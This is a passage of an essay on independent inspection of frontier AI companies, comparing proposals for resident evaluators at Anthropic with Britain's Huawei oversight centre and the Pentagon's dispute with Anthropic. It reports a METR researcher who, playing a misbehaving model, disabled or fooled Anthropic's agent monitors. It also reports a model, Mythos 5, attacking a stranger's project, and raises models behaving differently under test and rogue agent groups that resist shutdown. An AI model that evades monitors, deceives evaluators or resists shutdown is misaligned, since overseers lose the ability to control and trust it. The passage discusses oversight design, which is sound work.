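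METR has already tried a version of this. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that a current model, which has to write out its reasoning on hard problems, would find the same attack very difficult. An inspector outside the company could hardly have run such a test. GCHQ had made a similar argument for basing the inspectors inside Huawei.

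Gyges rejected the comparison with banks in September, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thought METR had too few people for the job, and that presenting it as a real check looked like an attempt to avoid oversight. The objection about authority is strong against a voluntary arrangement. The November proposal answers part of it, because a company could not revoke access that the law required, but the proposal does not by itself provide the staff.

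Others object to who is making the proposal. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026), which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep smaller competitors out.

This charge has some merit. A rich company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one, and a compulsory wait helps whoever is ahead when it begins. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

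But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good rule. The government's power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to propose it. How well the rule works depends largely on who writes the details. Britain got critical reports from a centre that Huawei owned, partly because GCHQ directed the technical work. Congress could adopt Amodei's idea and have an agency, not the companies, choose the evaluators and decide what they examine.

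### A different kind of distrust

Britain and the United States distrusted Huawei and TikTok because the Chinese state had power over their owners. Most frontier developers are American, and American officials mainly worry that the developers' models will act in ways the developers never intended or help criminals. This should make inspection easier. Inspectors can find careless mistakes more easily than they can prove sabotage, and an AI developer usually wants to know about its mistakes. Anthropic, for example, had good reason to help AISI work out why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project.

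The company's interests still differ from the public's. It may want to release a model before the inspectors finish, or to describe a serious fault as minor. Even if everyone at the company is honest, a model can perform differently under test than in use. Besides asking whether the supplier is deceiving them, as Huawei's inspectors had to, AI inspectors may have to ask whether the model is deceiving both them and the supplier.

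Other countries that want to evaluate the leading American models also have to rely on foreign companies. Britain's AISI depends on developers that answer to the American government, which could one day tell them to stop sharing unreleased models with Britain. Britain had more leverage over Huawei, which wanted to keep its British customers.

Domestic companies can also come under suspicion. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's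 ability to influence its models was a security risk.

The case against Kaspersky was similar, since the company could change its software after any inspection. The Pentagon could have dealt with part of the risk by running a fixed copy of the weights on its own computers and checking the hash. But the copy would still behave as Anthropic had trained it to, including any refusals the Pentagon disliked.

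The courts have not agreed about the government's motives. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute shows why it matters who runs a future inspection centre. The government that inspects an AI company may also be its customer and its opponent in court. If CAISI reported a dangerous flaw in Claude during such a dispute, many people would suspect a political motive, even if the flaw were real. The NCSC's findings on Huawei were easier to believe because the NCSC also argued publicly against removing Huawei too quickly, and because Huawei's own executives had agreed to the Oversight Board's reports.

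### Would a permanent centre be better than occasional tests?

METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than testing a single model when it goes on sale, at least for the danger that models will act against their developers' wishes. A permanent centre could do this and build up knowledge between assessments, as the Huawei centre did. If its staff knew an AI company's monitoring systems as well as the Banbury inspectors knew Huawei's code, they might recognise a weakness that a visitor would miss.

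Publishing regular verdicts would also help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept powerful AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The Oversight Board's reports put Huawei under public pressure, even though they could not force it to write better software. An American centre could not apply such pressure without publishing its findings.

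A permanent centre can also reassure people more than it should, as the Oversight Board's early reports on Huawei probably did. An AI centre might honestly report that it had found nothing alarming, and a minister or customer might take this to mean that the model was safe. The risk is greater if the inspectors doubt their own methods, as METR's October reviewers doubted Anthropic's. A useful verdict would have to include an estimate of how likely the inspectors were to notice a serious problem. They could measure this by having colleagues hide problems for them to find.

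Speed may be the hardest problem. METR's November verdict on Anthropic concerned the models of 15 July, about 16 weeks earlier. By then AISI had already published results for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Huawei also released new versions faster than Banbury could examine them, but a new version of a base station still did the same job. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, so a cyber verdict on the older model would have been badly misleading about the newer one. Evaluators already inside the company could start work while a model was still in training. METR found that companies could still shut down a rogue group of agents, but it expected the agents to become substantially harder to stop within months.
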